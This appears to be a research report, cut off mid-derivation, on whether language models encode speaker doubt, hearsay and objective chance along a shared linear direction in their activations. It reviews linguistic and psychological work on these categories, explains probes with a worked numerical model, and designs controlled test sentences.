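# Testing whether speaker doubt, hearsay and objective chance share one linear direction in language model activations

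## Three ways a sentence can leave a claim open

Speakers do not always assert a claim outright. Often they add a few words that leave it open, and those words also indicate why it is open. Take a claim about a bridge:

- "The bridge is closed."
- "I think the bridge is closed."
- "Reportedly the bridge is closed."
- "There is a 40% chance that the bridge will be closed."

The first sentence is a plain assertion. In the second, "I think" expresses the speaker's own doubt. In the third, "reportedly" marks the claim as hearsay, meaning that the information comes from somebody else. In the fourth, "a 40% chance" presents the closure as a matter of chance, which depends on how events in the world turn out.

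A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns every sentence it processes into long lists of numbers. Researchers can search those numbers for patterns that reflect what the sentence expresses. The question is whether doubt, hearsay and chance share one pattern, a general signal that a claim is unsettled, or have separate or partly overlapping patterns. Linguists and psychologists have argued for decades about how distinct these categories are in human language, and what to expect in a model depends partly on the answer.

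### Commitment and source

Linguists class doubt under epistemic modality and hearsay under evidentiality. Epistemic modality expresses how far a speaker commits to a claim, as with "may", "probably" or "I doubt". Evidentiality marks where the speaker's information comes from, such as sight, inference or another person's report. English speakers can mark evidentiality with optional words such as "reportedly", but more than a quarter of the world's languages build it into their grammar, according to *Speaking about knowledge* (Aikhenvald, 2023). Tariana, an Arawak language of northern Brazil, has five evidential markers, one of them for reports.

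Linguists disagree about whether evidentiality is a kind of epistemic modality or a separate category. Frank Palmer grouped the two together in an influential 1986 book. He argued that speakers who speculate, deduce, report what others have said or describe an appearance are all declining to present the claim as a fact, so all four kinds of statement belong to one system of commitment. Zygmunt Frajzyngier reached a similar view by ranking sources from most believable (what one has seen) to least believable (what one has heard from others). On this view, naming the source already indicates a degree of belief.

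De Haan, in *Evidentiality and Epistemic Modality*, disagrees with both. He argues that an epistemic modal evaluates the evidence, whereas an evidential only asserts that evidence exists. He draws partly on descriptions of particular languages. In Kashaya Pomo, a language of Northern California, speakers present every statement that carries an evidential as certain and true, and the reporting suffix in Iquito, a South American language, does not imply doubt about what is reported.

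He also has a test from grammar, which is that a fully grammatical evidential never falls within the scope of a negation. The Dutch sentence "Het moet een goede film zijn" can mean that the film must be good (a confident guess) or that people say it is good. To deny the "must" itself, Dutch switches to another verb, "hoeven", and the result loses the hearsay reading and can only mean that the film needn't be good. The example also shows why Palmer's view is tempting, since the same Dutch verb can express both a confident guess and hearsay.

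Aikhenvald also separates evidentiality from speaker doubt, and holds that evidentiality has no direct connection with truth or reliability. A speaker can lie by choosing the wrong evidential. She allows for overlaps, such as the French conditional, which speakers use for information that is both second-hand and uncertain.

The argument for separating hearsay from doubt is strong for languages with obligatory evidentials but weaker for English, where marking hearsay is optional. When a speaker says "the bridge is reportedly closed" instead of "the bridge is closed", listeners may well infer that the speaker is reluctant to commit to the claim. A link between hearsay and doubt in English would therefore be unsurprising, even if the two meanings differ.

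This debate does not treat chance as a separate category. Aikhenvald's definition of epistemic modality covers probability and possibility, so "a 40% chance" falls in the same category as "I doubt". The distinction between doubt and chance comes from the study of probability.

### Knowable and random

In this second literature, epistemic uncertainty is missing knowledge that one could in principle obtain, and aleatory uncertainty (machine-learning researchers write "aleatoric") is randomness in the world. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) illustrates the first with whether the Amazon is longer than the Nile, and the second with whether a fair coin will land heads at least once in two flips. It treats the two as independent dimensions because most events involve some of each. The result of a football match, for example, depends on the strength of the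 teams, which one can study, and on chance bounces of the ball.

Their paper tests whether English speakers mark the difference by choosing between confidence statements ("I am 70% sure") and likelihood statements ("I think there is a 70% chance"). They searched every *New York Times* article from 2008 and 2009 and extracted 965 statements of uncertainty. Of these, 361 used "sure", "confident" or "certain", and 604 used "chance", "likely", "likelihood" or "probability". Two judges who did not know the hypothesis coded the context of each statement. Likelihood wording accounted for 71% of the statements about future events and 45% of those about past events. It also accounted for 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic and 51% of those based on intuition or given without a basis. Of the 31 ways to divide the six word stems into two groups, the one the researchers had predicted best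 fitted the coded contexts.

Listeners notice the difference too. In one experiment, 128 students saw pairs of speakers, one of whom was "70% sure" of winning a poker tournament while the other thought there was "a 70% chance" of it. The students decided which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. In the main analysis, which included 105 students, participants matched an average of 7.78 of 10 such rationales as predicted, where guessing would give 5. Both speakers gave the same number, so the stated probability cannot explain the result.

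A further experiment tested the reverse, whether the wording changes how people reason. In it, 299 students estimated how likely it was that a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. They knew how often Tom wears caps, and they had either a vague sense or a somewhat clearer impression of having seen him in one. About half filled in "I am __% sure" and the rest "I'd say there is a __% chance". The average answer did not differ reliably between the wordings, but students relied more on the remembered impression with "sure" and more on Tom's habits with "chance". Both effects were small (ω² of 0.03 and 0.04, a rough estimate of the share of variation each explains).

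These results support a distinction between doubt and chance in English, but two complications arise when looking for it in a model. First, Ülkümen and colleagues opened most of their likelihood statements with "I think" or "I'd say" so that both kinds would sound equally subjective, which means most of their chance sentences also contain a marker of doubt. Second, the two kinds of wording differ in implied probability, meaning how likely a reader takes the claim to be after reading the sentence. When 154 students chose whichever wording sounded more natural and then filled in a number, the average was 74.7% with "sure" and 53.2% with "chance". The kind of uncertainty and the amount of it are correlated in ordinary usage, so a fair test has to hold the amount fixed.

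Another marker is the grammatical subject. In *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017) asked whether "I" places the uncertainty in the speaker and "it" places it in the world. Some of their evidence suggests this. When 131 students in Norway chose the more natural phrase in Norwegian, they picked "I am" 88% of the time for settled facts, such as whether Lithuania lies south of Latvia, 64% for predictable future matters, and 37% for two unknowable matters, life on other planets and the existence of Robin Hood.

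However, the pattern did not hold for dice rolls, which are one of the clearest examples of chance. Of 212 participants recruited online, 48.8% chose "I am" to describe a roll. The odds did affect the choice, as 60.6% chose "I am" for an outcome with an 83% probability and 39.8% for one with a 50% probability.

In one study, 256 French speakers judged football predictions with "it is" to be more informative and more statistical than those with "I am", although they thought both forms conveyed the same probability. In an experiment with 81 students in Birmingham, an expert seemed more knowledgeable when using "I am", but a novice seemed more knowledgeable when using "it is". The pronoun is therefore a poor indicator of whether a speaker is expressing doubt or describing chance. The choice between "sure" and "chance" is a better indicator, though it also reflects only a tendency.

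None of these experiments compared hearsay with doubt and chance. The threefold division combines two schemes that developed separately. Linguists such as de Haan and Aikhenvald distinguish hearsay from doubt but say little about chance as a separate category, while the psychologists distinguish doubt from chance but leave out hearsay.

### Where the categories run together

"The bridge might be closed" expresses doubt if the authorities have already decided and the speaker hasn't heard. It expresses chance if the decision depends on tonight's wind. A reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. Similarly, the outcome of a die is random before the throw and fixed but unknown once the die lies under a cup, yet "a 50% chance of an even number" sounds natural at either time. People do respond to the difference, since earlier studies that Juanchich and colleagues review found that participants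 in hypothetical scenarios preferred to bet before the throw, while those in real situations preferred to guess after it.

Hearsay can also convey doubt. A speaker can say "they say the bridge is safe" to signal disbelief, while a journalist may write "reportedly" out of professional habit, without doubting the claim. Some sentences belong to two categories. One statement in the *New York Times* sample reports other people's estimate of about a 5% chance of extreme warming, so it is hearsay about chance.

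A marker of doubt need not express doubt either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and language models communicate uncertainty, gives the example of telling someone that they "might have misunderstood" a paragraph. The speaker may be sure of this and only being polite. The review also reports that such words correspond only loosely to numbers. People use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

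If English speakers often use hearsay to convey doubt, a model trained on English text may well treat the two alike. An overlap between them would then accurately reflect usage, and would not be evidence that the model has failed to learn a distinction.

### Activations, directions and probes

Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of often thousands of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of steps called layers. Most current models are transformers, whose central mechanism is attention. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as a mechanism by which each token weights and aggregates information from other tokens in the input. In models that generate text from left to right, a token can use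 information only from itself and earlier tokens. The full stop in "Reportedly the bridge is closed." is the same token as the full stop in "The bridge is closed.", but its vector can differ because it can include information from "reportedly".

A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h^{(\ell+1)} = h^{(\ell)} + u^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector for one token as it enters layer $\ell$, and $u^{(\ell)}$ is that layer's update. The running total is the residual stream. From here on, an activation is the residual stream vector for a given token at a given layer.

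We can picture an activation as a point in a space with one axis per entry. A direction in that space is a vector $v$ of length 1 along which some property of the text varies. The position of an activation $h$ along the direction is the dot product $v \cdot h$, the sum of the products of matching entries. If sentences with "I think" consistently produce higher values of $v \cdot h$ than the same claims stated plainly, then $v$ tracks doubt, at least in those sentences.

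A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ produce a score $s$, and the second formula turns the score into a probability $p$ that the label applies. Suppose an activation had only three entries, $h = (2, 1, -1)$, and the probe had weights $w = (0.5, 0, -1)$ and constant $b = -1$. The score would be $1 + 0 + 1 - 1 = 1$, and the probability about 0.73. To train a probe, a researcher collects activations from labelled sentences and uses a fitting procedure to adjust $w$ and $b$ until the scores separate the labels as well as possible. The language model does not change. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction.

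A successful probe shows that the label can be recovered from a weighted sum of the activation's values. A probe alone cannot show whether the rest of the model uses that information.

### Expressed uncertainty and the model's own

The uncertainty at issue here is the uncertainty expressed in the text. For example, the sentence "reportedly the bridge is closed" expresses hearsay, whoever wrote it. How reliably a model answers questions about the bridge is a different quantity, which researchers can also try to measure.

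The uncertainty a model expresses in words can differ greatly from the uncertainty estimated from its internal numbers. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT answered incorrectly 67% of the time, yet it hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Its wording expressed almost no uncertainty, whatever reliability estimate one might have extracted from its internal numbers.

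Machine-learning researchers also divide uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric, but they usually mean the uncertainty of a model's predictions. Epistemic uncertainty here is the part that more training data can usually reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is the noise or ambiguity that remains. A model could have very little of either about the next word of a sentence that itself expresses a lot of doubt. This report uses the names "doubt" and "chance" to avoid confusing the uncertainty a sentence expresses with the uncertainty of the model's predictions.

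Most research on language models and uncertain language concerns the model's own confidence. Ulmer and colleagues gathered 53 publications since 2022 on verbalized uncertainty, in which a model states its confidence in words or numbers. Much less is known about how models represent uncertainty in other people's sentences. Four analyses could help show whether doubt, hearsay and chance share a direction. A researcher can train a probe on one category and test it on another, measure the angles between the categories' directions, erase one category from the activations and check whether the others can still be detected, or add one category's direction while the model runs and observe how its output changes. As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run all four on these categories. The available evidence concerns related concepts, such as truth and a model's verbal confidence, so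 it is only suggestive.

Whether the three categories share a direction matters to anyone who wants a single "uncertainty" probe, for instance to flag unsettled claims in the documents a model reads. Such a probe might be trained on sentences with "I think" and "perhaps", because these are easy to collect. If the categories share a direction, the probe may also detect rumours and forecasts, though it could not tell the three categories apart. If they do not, it could score well on every sentence of doubt in its test set and still classify "reportedly the bridge is closed" as a plain assertion.

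## What one direction, several directions or a mixture would look like

Whether a probe for doubt also detects rumours and forecasts depends on how doubt, hearsay and chance lie relative to each other in activation space. We represent each category $c$ by one vector, the category contrast $d_c$. It is the mean activation of many sentences with the category's markers, minus the mean activation of the same claims stated plainly. The doubt contrast, for instance, is the average shift in the activation when we add "I think" or a similar marker to a plain assertion.

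### Five hypotheses

The contrasts could relate to each other in five ways:

- One shared direction. All three contrasts point along the same unit vector $u$, so $d_c = a_c u$ with $a_c$ positive. Their lengths may differ.
- Separate directions. Each contrast is at right angles to the other two, so moving along one leaves the position along the others unchanged.
- A mixture. Each contrast is the sum of a part along $u$, which all three have in common, and a part along a direction $v_c$ that belongs to one category alone.
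- A pair. Two of the categories have a part in common and the remaining one does not. There are three possible pairs.
- No category direction. The model records hearsay by linking a claim to its source, and no vector stands for hearsay as such.

Linguists have given reasons to expect two of the pairs. Palmer groups doubt with hearsay, and Aikhenvald's definition of epistemic modality groups it with chance. There is less reason to pair hearsay with chance, although "reportedly" and "a 40% chance" both base the claim on something outside the speaker's mind.

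There is some behavioural evidence that models treat doubt and hearsay differently. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that five models discounted a remembered claim containing "probably", but four of them acted on a claim containing "reportedly" as readily as on a plain assertion. Separate directions would explain this, but so would a single direction along which "reportedly" moves the activation only a little.

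### The worked model

A small numerical example makes the differences exact. Each contrast has the form

$$d_c = a\,u + b\,v_c$$

where $u$, $v_{\text{doubt}}$, $v_{\text{hearsay}}$ and $v_{\text{chance}}$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The number $a$ sets how much the categories have in common, and $b$ sets how much is specific to each. The coordinates below give the position along $u$, $v_{\text{doubt}}$, $v_{\text{hearsay}}$ and $v_{\text{chance}}$, in that order.

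| Case | $a$ | $b$ | Doubt | Hearsay | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | $\sqrt2$ | 0 | $(\sqrt2, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(\sqrt2, 0, 0, 0)$ | $(\sqrt2, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 0, 0, 1)$ |
| Separate | 0 | $\sqrt2$ | $(0, \sqrt2, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 0, \sqrt2, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 0, \sqrt2)$ |

By Pythagoras, every contrast has length $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} = \sqrt2$. To represent a pair, we can give two categories their mixed contrasts and the third its separate contrast, which keeps all the lengths equal. This scheme doesn't cover the hypothesis of no category direction.

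Sentences in the same category differ in topic and wording, so their activations vary. In the worked model, this variation is normally distributed noise, independent across dimensions, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.5 in each. The activation of a plain assertion is $m$ plus noise, where $m$ is the mean activation of plain assertions, and the activation of a marked sentence is $m + d_c$ plus noise.

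Now suppose a researcher trains a probe to separate marked sentences of one category from plain assertions. The usual measure of its success is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random marked sentence above a random plain one. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Because the noise is the same in every dimension, the best probe points along the contrast itself. Measured from $m$, plain assertions then have an average score of 0 and marked sentences an average of $\sqrt2$, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gap in standard deviations is

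$$d' = \frac{\lVert d_c \rVert}{\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt2}{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

Draw one sentence of each kind at random and subtract the plain score from the marked one. The difference has a mean of $\lVert d_c \rVert$. Since the variances of independent scores add, its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt2$. The probe ranks the two sentences correctly whenever the difference is positive, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert d_c \rVert}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right) = \Phi(2) \approx 0.977$$

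where $\Phi(x)$ is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$.

This result depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the length of the contrast, which is always $\sqrt2$. The doubt, hearsay and chance probes therefore each reach 0.977 on their own category in all three cases, so testing each probe only on its own category cannot show how the categories relate.

### Telling doubt from hearsay

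Successfully training a classifier to tell doubt from hearsay directly also wouldn't prove that the model has no common direction for them. The two contrasts differ by $b(v_{\text{doubt}} - v_{\text{hearsay}})$, which has length $b\sqrt2$. The same formula gives an AUROC of 0.5 in the shared case, 0.977 in the mixed case and 0.998 in the separate case. A high score rules out identical contrasts, but it hardly distinguishes the mixed case, where half of each contrast's squared length lies along $u$, from the separate case, where none does.

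An activation could encode both how unsettled a claim is, through its position along $u$, and why, through its position along $v_c$. Even contrasts on exactly the same line can be told apart if their lengths differ. For example, if doubt markers shift activations by 2 along $u$ and hearsay markers shift them by 1, the gap of 1 gives a $d'$ of 2 and an AUROC of $\Phi(\sqrt2) \approx 0.92$.

The wording also makes the categories easy to classify, because "I doubt" and "reportedly" can produce different activations at the full stop however the model represents their meaning. We should therefore expect a classifier to separate the categories under almost any hypothesis.

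### Truth as a precedent for the mixture

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about truth. Several groups found a direction that separates true from false statements across many subjects, but others found that such directions failed on new tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) argues that different tasks have separate directions.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides can be right. They hypothesize that a model's activation space contains truth directions of every degree of generality. Some directions work for all kinds of truth, some for several kinds, and some for only one, such as truth within a fictional story. A probe trained on one kind of truth may pick up a blend of these directions.

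A general direction may therefore exist even when a probe fails on a new kind of truth, because the training data may have led the probe to a more specific one. If the probe succeeds, specific directions may still exist alongside the one it uses. Ying and colleagues support the hypothesis with transfer, geometry, erasure and steering experiments. They define a truth direction by what it encodes, whether or not it affects the model's output.

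Ying and colleagues also formalize the idea in a way that applies to uncertainty. For every group of domains, they posit a subspace shared by those domains and no others. A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of some chosen directions. Doubt, hearsay and chance would give seven subspaces: one for all three categories, one for each pair and one for each category alone. If the categories share one direction, only the subspace for all three has nonzero dimension. If they have separate directions, only the single-category subspaces do. In a mixture, both kinds do. If two categories share a direction that the third lacks, the subspace for that pair has nonzero dimension.

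Few results could refute a mixture, because seven subspaces of adjustable size can fit almost any pattern of transfer. Ying and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising the total size of the subspaces. For truth, the largest subspaces in the resulting fit are those shared by three to six domains. For uncertainty, the size of each subspace would be more informative than the fact that some mixture fits.

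The answer may also change from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, report that truth directions emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later ones for reasoning tasks, and that instructions in the prompt alter them. Similarly, doubt and hearsay could have separate directions in early layers, where the activation mostly reflects the words, that converge in later layers. Each hypothesis therefore has to specify a layer and a kind of prompt.

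### How large is the shared part?

Researchers have also found mixtures for concepts other than truth. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) examines how models track the time since an event. A single plane fitted to six event types together recovered 78.5% of the decoding signal carried by planes fitted to each type separately. The remaining type-specific directions still outperformed random subspaces in all 24 combinations of model and event type.

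*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) measures the shared part more directly. Each of its role vectors is the activations under a prompt that assigns an occupation minus the activations under a default prompt. The average of six role vectors accounted for 36% to 76% of each vector's squared length in a Qwen model and 65% to 84% in a Llama model. In the worked model's mixed case, the part along $u$ accounts for 50%.

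These percentages need a baseline, because each role vector is itself part of the average. If six vectors of equal length were at right angles to each other, their average would still account for one sixth (17%) of each one's squared length. The measured shares are well above that. With three categories, the baseline is one third, so a researcher who averages the doubt, hearsay and chance contrasts would find a sizeable "shared" part even if the three had separate directions.

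*Written Once, Read Differently* (2026), on how a model's answers influence its later ones, avoids this by leaving the tested domain out when estimating the shared direction. In the worked model, we could average two contrasts and measure how much of the third lies along that average. The share is then correctly zero in the separate case. In the mixed case it is a third, below the true half, because the average still contains the parts specific to those two categories. Averaging all three contrasts gives two thirds, which is too high, so the two estimates are most useful together.

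In the mixed case, the difference between means used in the category contrast is $u + v_c$, which contains both the shared part and the specific part in full. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that trained probes pick up task-specific variation and that mean differences capture only the shared component, but the claim about mean differences cannot hold in general.

Treating $u$ as orthogonal to the specific directions is also a simplification. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits the representation of a word used as a verb, such as "walk", into a part for the word, a part for the verb class and a part specific to the combination. In trained models, the specific part was not orthogonal to the others. If a category's specific part has a component along $u$ in real activations, there is no unique way to separate what is shared from what is specific.

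### Hearsay as a link to a source

The best support for the remaining hypothesis comes from a study of belief. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". To complete both correctly, a model has to distinguish the believed colour from the real one.

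The researchers used a method called Distributed Alignment Search to search for the part of the activation responsible. It looks for a small subspace such that copying only that part of the activation from one text into another changes the answer in the intended way. At the colour word, the subspace that controlled answers about belief also controlled answers about reality. In three model families, its effect on answers about reality was 87% to 95% as large as its effect on answers about belief. The researchers call this subspace a value slot because it holds the colour without determining whose colour it is.

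The difference between belief and reality lay at the end of the query, in subspaces that the researchers call routers. They took the router part from a text about another object in a different colour and copied it into a query that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then answered with the colour that Anna believed in, and never with the colour from the other text. The copied part had therefore changed which stored value the model retrieved, rather than supplying a value itself. The belief and reality routers were nearly orthogonal, and each had little effect on queries of the other type. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2, one of the models, reduced accuracy on belief queries from 96% to zero.

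Hearsay could work in the same way. After "The neighbours say the bridge is closed", a model might store "closed" for the bridge with a link to the neighbours, and use the link only when it is asked what they said. This fits hearsay with a named source better than "reportedly", which names no source. The same mechanism could extend to doubt, with the speaker as the source, but a 40% chance has no particular person to link to.

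Steele and colleagues also show that a classifier can succeed without finding what controls the model's answer. In a Qwen model, a linear probe on the colour word distinguished belief from reality with perfect accuracy in layers 1 to 28, but the value slot at that word, the part of the activation that controlled the answer, did not separate the two.

A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), comes closer to the three categories. It compares nine ways of giving an object a second colour, including "Possibly", reported speech, beliefs, dreams and paintings. The directions that separated each context from reality shared one dominant component, which accounted for about 40% of the variance, but also had parts specific to each type. Probes transferred well between reported speech and belief, and between "Possibly" and hypothetical statements, but less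 well across those groups. This looks like a mixture in which hearsay and possibility are not closely related.

This study is weak evidence about uncertainty, though. The texts also stated the object's real colour, so "Possibly, the cup is green" didn't make the colour uncertain. The researchers grouped the contexts by meaning, and each group had only two or three. When they tested sentences such as "Alice might believe the cup is blue", models often answered with the actual colour, so it is unclear whether models distinguish possibilities from facts the way they distinguish beliefs from facts.

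### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses lead to different results in the four analyses, at least when noise and wording do not interfere.

| Hypothesis | Train on one category, test on another | Angles between contrasts | Erase one category, retest the others | Steer with one category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | Works for every pair | Near 0° | The others become undetectable | The same kind of change, whichever category supplies the direction |
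| Separate directions | Chance level | Near 90° | No effect on the others | Changes specific to that category |
| A mixture | Above chance, but below the within-category score | In between | The others are harder to detect | Some changes in common, some specific |
| A pair | Above chance within the pair only | Below 90° within the pair, near 90° otherwise | Only the other member of the pair is harder to detect | Changes in common within the pair only |
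| No category direction for hearsay | Unreliable, since hearsay probes depend on wording | Unstable across markers and sources | The model can still answer who made the claim | Adding the hearsay contrast does not create a link to a source |

The steering predictions also depend on the parts of a contrast affecting the output roughly in proportion to their length. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* gives a reason to be cautious about this assumption. In its Qwen model, adding the whole role vector improved the steering score by 22.8 percentage points, and adding only the role-specific part improved it by 16.9. Adding only the shared part improved it by 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for a random direction, even though the researchers added the shared part at a slightly larger size. A mixture like this would look partly shared in the angles but almost entirely separate in steering.

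Poorly controlled test sentences can also produce a result that looks like a mixture. Suppose the categories have separate directions, but every chance sentence begins "I think there is a 70% chance". If the effects of the two markers add up, the measured chance contrast is $\sqrt2\,v_{\text{chance}} + \sqrt2\,v_{\text{doubt}}$. The doubt term makes up half of the contrast's squared length, and is there only because the sentences include "I think".

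## Building sentences that differ only in the kind of uncertainty

Researchers can rule out many cases where doubt, hearsay and chance only appear to be mixed by controlling the wording before they record any activations. The sentences should all make the same claim and differ only in the kind of uncertainty. This is hard because each kind is expressed with different grammar, and all three usually make the claim seem less likely.

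### Choosing the claims

The sentences should make claims that the model has no knowledge of from training. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) reports that what a model learned in training influences how it reads a text. After "I think London is the capital of France", the activation may reflect the falsehood of the claim as well as the speaker's doubt. Claims about invented places avoid this problem, such as "The Velmar bridge will be closed on Friday." Each claim also has to suit all three kinds of uncertainty. A bridge closure does, because a speaker can doubt it or hear about it from a neighbour, and it can depend on the weather.

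Every category should use the same claims. If the hearsay sentences came from gossip columns and the chance sentences from weather reports, a probe could separate them by differences between the claims, without using the uncertainty markers. A probe could also pick up differences in how well supported the claims are. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), a linear estimator predicted the grade of evidence behind medical claims from the activations. Its median accuracy across models was 47.1%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four grades.

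The number of claims also matters. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested whether AI memory systems preserve a claim's status, such as rumour, more often when a note states that status in a labelled field than in brackets. With ten claims about office work, the advantage of the labelled field was 3.7 percentage points on each of two models, and the confidence intervals included zero. With sixty claims from seven areas, it was 15.8 points on one model and 15.3 on the other, and neither interval included zero. The small set had also suggested a difference between model families, which disappeared with the larger set.

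Kwon calculated the intervals by resampling claims rather than individual trials, because trials that share a claim are not independent. The same applies here, because the 120 sentences are only ten claims in twelve versions each.

### One item in full

An item consists of all the versions of one claim. In this example, the plain assertion is "The Velmar bridge will be closed on Friday." The table shows the words that the other versions add before it.

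| Strength | Doubt | Hearsay | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | I know for certain that | The official notice confirms that | It is inevitable that |
| Strong | I am almost certain that | A reliable source says that | There is a 95% chance that |
| Middling | I think that | People say that | There is a 60% chance that |
| Weak | I doubt that | An anonymous post claims that | There is a 5% chance that |

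One further version is longer than the plain assertion but equally definite: "On the road to the coast, the Velmar bridge will be closed on Friday." The strength labels in the table are guesses until readers have rated the sentences.

Each category needs several markers at each strength, since a probe trained only on "I think" may learn to detect the word "think". Other markers of moderate doubt include "I suspect that", "My guess is that" and "Perhaps". Hearsay markers include "I was told that", "Word is that" and "Reportedly", and chance markers include "The odds are three to two that" and "In six cases out of ten".

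The test set should use claims and markers that don't appear in training. With 120 claims and six moderate markers per category, a researcher could train on 80 claims with four markers and test on the other 40 claims with the remaining two. That gives 320 training sentences and 80 test sentences per category. All versions of a claim should be in the same set. A probe that works for new claims but fails for new markers has probably learned to recognize particular words.

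### Confounds in the wording

Each sentence should contain markers from only one category, which rules out "I think there is a 60% chance" and "reportedly it may close". Markers from different categories can also share ordinary words. For example, "I think" and "I was told" both contain "I", so a probe that detects the first person would transfer from doubt to hearsay. Including "Perhaps" and "People say", which don't contain "I", makes it possible to check for this.

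Marked sentences are also longer than plain ones, so all three contrasts could include an effect of length that would look like a shared direction. The padded plain assertion controls for this. Kwon similarly added neutral text to the bracketed notes until they were the longest in the experiment. The padded notes preserved the claim's status no better than the short ones, so length could not explain the advantage of the labelled field. The padding should come in several lengths because the markers do: "There is a 60% chance that" is longer than "I think that".

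The marker should be in the same position in every category. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) taught GPT-3 to express uncertainty alongside its answers. It was correct 63% of the time when the expression came before the answer and 80% when it came after. It also helps to put the marker first, because the activations at every token of the claim can then include information from it.

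Hearsay sentences usually contain a reporting verb and mention other people, so a hearsay probe could be detecting words like "say" or "people" rather than the second-hand source. "Reportedly" marks hearsay without either, so it belongs in the test set. Another useful control is "I can tell you that the Velmar bridge will be closed on Friday", which has a verb of telling but no second-hand source.

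The certain versions control for several of these confounds at once. "I know for certain that" contains "I", a verb and a subordinate clause, just as "I think that" does. Subtracting the certain version instead of the plain assertion gives a second contrast for each category:

$$\tilde d_c = \text{mean}(\text{middling version of } c) - \text{mean}(\text{certain version of } c)$$

This subtraction removes most of the effect of grammar. If doubt and hearsay share a direction in the ordinary contrasts but not after this subtraction, the shared direction probably came from the grammar.

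Expressions of certainty are hard to choose. "Must" is unsuitable because it signals a conclusion rather than knowledge. *The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) illustrates this with "It must have been a Tuesday (but I don't know for sure)". "100%" is also a poor choice. Zhou and colleagues examined 100 uses of it in the Pile, a large collection of training text, and found that 44 were negated, as in "not 100% sure", and only three expressed complete certainty.

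Chance sentences often contain digits, which a probe can detect easily. The set should therefore include chance sentences without digits, such as "The odds are three to two that", and plain assertions with them, such as "Bridge 60 will be closed on Friday." The pair "I am 60% sure" and "There is a 60% chance" is especially useful because it gives doubt and chance the same number. Common percentages have associations of their own, so the set should also include a few less common numbers. Zhou and colleagues found that 50%, 95% and 100% are unusually frequent in the Pile, and suggest phrases such as "95% confidence interval" as one source.

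Negation can also produce a false overlap, since doubt ("I am not sure"), hearsay ("unconfirmed") and chance ("unlikely") all have negative forms. The moderate markers above avoid these forms. To measure the effect of negation separately, a researcher can add "The Velmar bridge will not be closed on Friday" and its marked versions.

### Tense and open outcomes

English speakers favour chance wording for future events, so a probe for chance may detect the future tense instead. Every version of the example item is therefore about Friday.

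The sentences need to match in whether the outcome is already settled as well as in tense, because a future event may already be decided. Model activations seem to reflect this difference. *Representation Without Control* (2026) derived a direction from 756 pairs of prompts that described an outcome as either realised or still open. In Google's Gemma model, this direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in a held-out set and a newly generated one, though less clearly when the prompts had a different format.

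One control is to put a context sentence before each version. Half of the items could begin with "The council has already decided whether to close the Velmar bridge", and the other half with "Tonight's wind will determine whether the Velmar bridge has to close." Using every marker with both contexts separates the effect of the marker from the effect of an open outcome. After the first context, "a 60% chance" can only describe what the speaker knows, so if the chance contrast is the same in both contexts, the model may be responding to the phrase and not to randomness.

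Any other text in the prompt should be the same for every sentence. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the directions for factual and non-factual statements can shift as a conversation proceeds, though much less when the preceding text was a story. Doubt sentences from a chat and hearsay sentences from a news article would differ in context as well as in their markers.

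### Implied probability

The hardest confound to remove is implied probability. A reader might rate the closure 90% likely after the plain assertion, but only 70% likely after "I think that", "People say that" or "There is a 70% chance that". If the model has a direction for how likely a claim is, all three uncertain versions will differ from the plain assertion along that direction, even if the model has no general signal for unsettled claims.

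We can see the effect in the worked model. Take the separate case, where each contrast is $\sqrt2\,v_c$, and add a new direction $r$ at right angles to the others. Suppose that activations move by 1 along $r$ for every 20 points that the implied probability falls, and that each marker lowers it from 90 to 70. The contrasts become

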